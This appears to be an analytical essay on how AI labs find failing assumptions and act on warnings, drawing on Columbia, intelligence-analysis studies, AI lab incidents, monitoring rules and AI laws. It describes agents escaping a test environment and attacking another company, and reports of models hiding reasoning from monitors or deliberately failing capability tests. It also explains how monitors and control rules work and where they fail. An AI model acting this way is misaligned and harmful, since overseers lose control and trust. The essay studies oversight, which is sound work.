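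That last question is useful for examining default futures because many of them began as accurate descriptions. But how well a check works depends on who does it. In 1973 the head of research in Israeli military intelligence reassessed the conception from time to time but never departed from it. A key assumptions check also informs the reader's judgment without necessarily leading to action, whereas Assumption-Based Planning ends in actions.

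A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. Some engineers who write safety cases also list "defeaters", possibilities that would undermine a claim if true. For example, if a lab argues that a model can't carry out a serious cyberattack because it failed the tests, one defeater is that the model failed on purpose, and another is that criminals have better tools than the testers did. A defeater can serve as a signpost, but only if somebody keeps looking for it after the lab has approved the model. A safety case typically covers one system, so its defeaters may not include the next model arriving early.

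A lab can test an assumption by recording a probability for it and scoring that forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose a lab gives an 80% chance that a safeguard will be ready on time. If it is ready, the score is 0.04 (0.2²), and if it is late, the score is 0.64 (0.8²). Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

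A lab needs many scores to learn much, because even a perfectly judged 80% forecast should fail one time in five. If the lab's safeguards really are ready 80% of the time, its 80% forecasts will score 0.16 on average. If they average 0.40, the safeguards have been ready only 40% of the time, and the lab should stop planning as though they will be ready. A company with dozens of internal deadlines a year could learn this fairly quickly, without waiting for a dangerous model. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) argues that intelligence agencies would make better judgments if they coordinated forecasting more closely with techniques such as the key assumptions check.

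*Future-Back Threat Modeling* (Vu, 2026; revised from a November 2025 paper) proposes a computer security method that starts much like a premortem. A company imagines that it has already suffered a serious loss, then works backwards to the safety assumptions that make such a loss seem unlikely today. It rates how fragile each assumption is and lists early signs of failure, which Vu calls flags. Before adding a safeguard in response to a flag, the company tests the assumption, for example with a decoy system that attracts attackers. Managers then decide what to do about the result.

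This method adds testing to a list of signposts. A lab that assumes its isolated test environment has no internet connection can try to reach the internet from inside it. That test would have exposed the problem at Anthropic in minutes. Vu illustrates the method with a hypothetical financial technology company, which explains how it would work but is not evidence that it does.

### Do these methods improve anyone's judgment?

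The case for Assumption-Based Planning comes mostly from its developers. Dewar says that a typical application reveals at least one or two unstated assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. In late 2000, for example, his team told a manufacturing company's head of planning that the company's plans seemed to assume that the economic boom would continue. He was taken aback, but agreed that the company should think about a downturn. The market fell before it had finished doing so. The exercise found the right assumption, but too late for the company to prepare fully. Many people in 2000 were also worried about the boom without using any method.

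Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and that following a plan over time can't prove it either without a competing plan for comparison. They suggest judging a method by whether planners find it useful, and say theirs succeeds by that measure. This is a weak test, because planners might value a method that reassures them or impresses their superiors.

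Researchers have more closely studied structured analytic techniques, the family of methods that includes the key assumptions check. American intelligence agencies adopted these techniques widely after their errors about Iraq's weapons. In 2016, Artner and colleagues found that the agencies had made little effort to learn whether the techniques worked. The few existing studies had mixed results. In a 2000 study, a structured way of testing hypotheses made military analysts markedly more accurate in one experiment but had little effect in another.

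Artner and colleagues also read 63 intelligence reports as a pilot study. Only 18 showed any use of the techniques. Those 18 generally covered more possible outcomes, while most of the others assumed that present trends would continue. The difference is encouraging because the assumption that present trends will continue is a default future. But the reviewers could see which reports had used a technique, and analysts may have chosen the techniques for subjects that already seemed open-ended. The pilot also didn't check which reports turned out to be right.

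Chang and colleagues, including Mandel and Tetlock, published a critique of the techniques in 2018. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) restates its two main points. The first is that the techniques treat bias as running in only one direction. Analysts learn to beware of overconfidence, but some studies have found them already underconfident, so the warning could make their judgments worse. The second is that the techniques can increase noise, the random variation between people who judge the same evidence. A technique with many loosely defined steps gives people more places to differ, so it can look rigorous while producing less consistent answers.

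A lab's list of assumptions could have two problems. One team might rate an assumption "robust" while another rates it "fragile" because nobody had defined the words. Employees who had written down 40 ways to be wrong might also come to doubt everything equally and give no extra attention to the three that mattered.

The best-known structured technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists possible explanations across the top of a table and evidence down the side, rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it. Its inventor, the CIA veteran Richards Heuer, doubted that it needed much testing. In a 2010 email he asked, "Can't we have confidence in making a common sense judgment" that it would help?

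*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a test of the technique on 50 British analysts. Half of them, chosen at random, received half a day's training and used the technique. Everyone had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him. The most likely tribe had a 46% probability. Nine of the 25 analysts using the technique chose that tribe, compared with eight of the 24 others who gave an answer. Random guessing would have produced about six in each group.

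The technique seems to have led analysts to overlook some useful information. Only three of the trained analysts took the tribes' sizes into account, compared with 13 of the others, probably because the technique has no place for them. Most trained analysts also departed from their instructions. Only five relied solely on the evidence against each tribe, as taught, and nine reached a conclusion that didn't match their own table.

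The result most relevant to a lab was more favourable. Fifteen of the 25 trained analysts checked whether their conclusion would still hold if their assumptions changed, but only one of the 25 others did. The technique required this check, so the result mainly shows that people will question their assumptions when a procedure requires it and seldom do so otherwise. The technique didn't make them more accurate in this experiment, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. The analysts were also given all the relevant facts, whereas a planner has to find the assumptions first.

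None of these studies tested Assumption-Based Planning, which doesn't ask anyone to choose between explanations. But they give a lab reason to keep its procedure short, define its terms and score its forecasts. Mandel and Tetlock also recommend averaging several people's estimates, which cancels out some of the noise. For the lead-time calculation, five engineers could separately estimate how long the safeguard will take, and the lab could use the average.

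### The assumptions nobody notices

One objection to all these methods is that nobody can list an assumption they haven't noticed. But some unnoticed assumptions can be found by examining the plan itself. As evidence that the Army was assuming its long-range weapons would work, Dewar and colleagues point out that the draft relied heavily on those weapons and included nothing about what to do if they failed.

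Outsiders can notice some of what insiders miss. Dewar recommends showing people a list of assumptions and telling them it contains every load-bearing one the planners could think of, because a fresh reader may then notice an obvious omission. He says some of the most critical hidden assumptions come to light this way. It works less well if the reader shares the planners' default future. Dewar and colleagues want insiders to identify the assumptions, since they know the organisation, but say it is almost better for outsiders to imagine what could change.

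Planners can also check again for assumptions whenever the plan changes, because a solution brings its own. Dewar describes a company that responds to a cheaper competitor by rebuilding its factory in a novel way. The company then depends on new equipment arriving on time and on stable interest rates, neither of which mattered before. Similarly, a lab that starts monitoring a model's written reasoning depends on that reasoning being a reasonably accurate guide to what the model is doing.

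Scored forecasts can show that an assumption is missing even when nobody can name it. For instance, the AI Futures Project's August model implied that the speed-up the group estimated in November was very unlikely. That was a good reason to look for something the model had left out and to trust its other forecasts less in the meantime.

Finally, some precautions work whichever assumption fails. OpenAI hadn't foreseen how its long-running model would misbehave, but its limits on the model's use still helped, and they would have been just as useful if the model had failed in another way.

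## What makes an organisation act on a warning?

A lab can write down its assumptions, watch for signs that they are failing, and still carry on as before when a sign appears. At Nokia, in Israeli intelligence and at OpenAI, somebody gave a warning and the plan stayed the same. If that usually happens, a lab gains little from finding better ways to produce warnings.

### Three requests for a picture

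The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day but couldn't tell how much damage it had done. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that NASA staff and contractors made three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, which the US military might have been able to take.

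One request for pictures reached the military before the chair of the mission management team had it cancelled. She had asked colleagues whether anyone had a formal requirement for the pictures, but not the engineers assessing the damage. Those engineers needed pictures to find out whether the damage to the wing was dangerous, but their managers wanted evidence of danger before requesting any. The board wrote that the engineers were "having to prove that the situation was unsafe", the reverse of NASA's usual rule. The engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch had faced the same demand.

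The engineers also didn't know what counted as a "mandatory" request or who could approve one. Rodney Rocha, who helped lead them, drafted an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he didn't want to bypass his managers.

Taking the pictures would have meant turning the shuttle and interrupting its work. NASA had also promised to finish a major stage of the International Space Station by February 2004, and treating foam as a danger to the shuttle might have delayed later launches. The chair also thought that nobody could do much about a damaged wing, in which case pictures would have been useless. A study that NASA did for the board after the accident concluded that another shuttle, *Atlantis*, might have rescued the crew if managers had learned of the damage within about a week of launch. Nobody had worked this out during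 the flight. People easily dismiss a warning when they can't see what they would do about it, which is a reason to plan the response before the warning comes.

Unlike the managers, the investigators knew how the flight had ended. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and the engineers' own analysis did not show that this strike was fatal. A reasonable manager could have thought the wing was probably fine. But even if the chance of fatal damage was, say, 2%, finding out would have been worth losing a few hours of experiments.

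### Why people keep quiet

Rocha's unsent email is typical of what researchers call employee silence. In *Organizational Silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) proposed that staff keep quiet when they share the beliefs that speaking up about problems is dangerous and that it isn't worth the effort. They suggested that managers who fear criticism and think they know best encourage both beliefs.

Their paper proposed a theory, and later studies tested parts of it. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees, mostly in professional jobs, and 34 remembered a time when they had felt unable to raise a problem with their bosses. They most often feared being seen as troublemakers. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, found that employees follow unspoken rules even under bosses who have never punished anyone. One is not to go over the boss's head. Another is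 not to raise a problem without solid data or a solution, so employees may demand of themselves the proof that *Columbia*'s managers demanded of the engineers.

*Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) compared fear with the sense of having influence. Fear was more closely linked to whether people held back concerns, and the sense of influence to whether they spoke up. Most of this research relies on self-reports, so it is weak evidence of causes. Still, it suggests that an anonymous hotline may reduce fear without persuading people that a call will change anything.

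### Warnings that executives heard

Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's security practices before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models would come out on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) in The New York Times, which saw the messages.

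杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the Times report, adds that the two employees saw no new safeguards follow. The summary also reports an OpenAI spokesman's reply that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. But the two employees' warning had already reached the top of the company. The executives could see from the release calendar how far a delay would set them back, but nobody could tell them how much harm might come from leaving the tests unmonitored.

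On 27 June, OpenAI had a second chance to act, according to the technical report it published in August. A security tool detected something scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to a cyberattack test and found that agents were using a software server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call responders advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary. Eight days later, when the same agents had knocked the server out, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the messages.

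The responders may have had good reasons, since odd behaviour is common in such tests and the agents were supposed to be attacking software. But the test would continue unless someone made a case for stopping it.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since reversed this for one kind of warning. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes monitors that watch a model while it trains or takes a test. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available written reasoning. If the system finds that the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is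 false.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a lab gets 100 severe alerts a year, five of them real. Within half an hour, staff confirm one real alert and rule out 69 false ones, leaving 30 unresolved, of which four are real. Under the old habit all 30 runs would continue, whereas the new rule stops them all, 26 unnecessarily. The rule is worthwhile if letting a real incident run does more than 6.5 times as much harm as an unnecessary pause (26 ÷ 4). A pause loses some hours of computing, while OpenAI lost weeks of research to the Hugging Face incident, so the rule looks worthwhile.

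People could still undermine it. A tired engineer with a deadline might decide at minute 29 that an alarm is false, and each earlier false alarm makes that easier. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

The rule also applies only to alarms from the monitoring system. It would probably have stopped the test on 27 June, but it would not have helped the two employees, who were complaining that there was no monitoring. In August, OpenAI was still writing a wider protocol for warnings from staff as well as machines. It is meant to define which behaviour people must report, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. Nobody had settled the equivalent questions for *Columbia* before the flight.

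OpenAI has given up substantial research time and computing power since the incident. Straight afterwards, it paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It estimated that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the monitoring covered every internal use of models with tools by 18 November.

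OpenAI called these halts after its models had broken into another company and after it had evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest cyberattack threshold in its safety framework. The halts show that the company will stop expensive work after a public failure, but they are weaker evidence that it would stop for a warning alone.

### Doubts about the strongest models

Employees are giving such warnings now. In *AI employees sound alarm*, published by the news site Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Her sources said these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Several employees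 said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first.

An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Neither spokesperson disputed that employees had these doubts.

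Mills spoke to more than two dozen people, all unnamed in the article. That is a lot for a news story, but it can't show how common their view is. If 5% of a company's 6,000 employees hold it, that is 300 people, far more than a reporter needs. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to reporters than contented ones. Readers can't tell how many of the sources had worked with the models themselves, or whether "impossible to control" describes one bad test or a general pattern.

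Sources in the article said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version for the people monitoring them. If so, an alarm under OpenAI's new rule that depends on written reasoning would fail with the models where it is most needed. OpenAI's monitors also look at a model's actions and internal activity, which should help, but OpenAI has not published evidence of how well they work when the written reasoning is false.

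### Evaluators inside the company

An outsider with enough access could check claims like these. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Their job is to verify that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.

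Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that by 15 October the company had started giving this access to a team from METR and was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's criteria for independence include holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially. Six METR employees received desks, equipment and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the publication of their conclusions but can remove confidential details.

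METR's heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic's research pace shows how this limit works. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether a finding depended on them. Readers therefore knew that something was missing and roughly how much it mattered, neither of which they would learn from an ordinary company report.

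Critics doubt that overseers can restrain a company that chose them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators who sit beside much better-paid Anthropic staff to end up applying for jobs there, and compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

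The comparison with Enron is only partly fair. Arthur Andersen earned large fees from Enron, whereas METR is funded by donations and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. But METR depends on AI companies for access to their models, which it could lose. It has not been deferential so far. In May it criticised Anthropic's case on automated research and expected the company to revise the text.

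Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Evaluators in the role Amodei describes can verify, report and assess, but they can't stop anything. In November Amodei called for legislation that would include embedded evaluators. Such a law would at least make it harder for a company to remove them.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from models that the company uses only internally. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and if it arises in one of three ways: a model gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.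 The law imposes no duty on developers for dangers outside this list, such as an update that encourages vulnerable people to act rashly.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Most categories of incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face incident injured nobody and began in a test, so lawyers could dispute whether it would count.

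SB 53 does more for staff who speak up. It protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to a manager with the power to investigate. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief directors every quarter. The updates are a sensible way to counter the belief that speaking up changes nothing. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove that it would have punished them anyway.

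New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's law, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and relies on the state's general whistleblower law to protect employees. Legislators first passed a version that banned companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version agreed with the governor dropped that ban.

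The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. It comes closest to dealing with unlisted risks, because companies that sign must look beyond four named dangers (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation) for other risks their models could pose to public health, safety, rights or society. They must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and they promise not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns. They also commit to going ahead with a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable.

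Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that these European duties may not apply to the model mainly responsible for the recent attack, a model OpenAI never intended to release.

### Who has to prove what?

A rule shifts the burden of proof if work stops while the evidence is unclear. By that test, most of these arrangements add information without shifting the burden.

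| Arrangement | While the evidence is unclear | Does it shift the burden? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | Staff are expected to pause the activity | Yes, for severe automated alerts |
| EU code's test of acceptable risk | The company may not go ahead | On paper, but the company judges its own case |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | The company decides, and the evaluators publish their view | No |
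| Incident reports in all three jurisdictions | Work continues | No |
| California's protection for employees | Work continues | Only in a dispute about retaliation |

The executives who got the two employees' emails had enough information, but another report can still do some good. A company that knows METR will publish its doubts has a reason to deal with them before publication, and regulators who receive dozens of incident reports may notice a pattern that no single company can see.

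A lab could apply OpenAI's principle on a smaller scale, since no company could operate if any employee's worry stopped all work. When an employee or an embedded evaluator warns that a test is unsafe, a named person outside the release team would have a week to explain in writing why it can continue. Without that explanation, the test would pause. If OpenAI had worked this way in the spring, someone would have had to explain in writing why it was safe to run cyberattack tests that nobody was monitoring.
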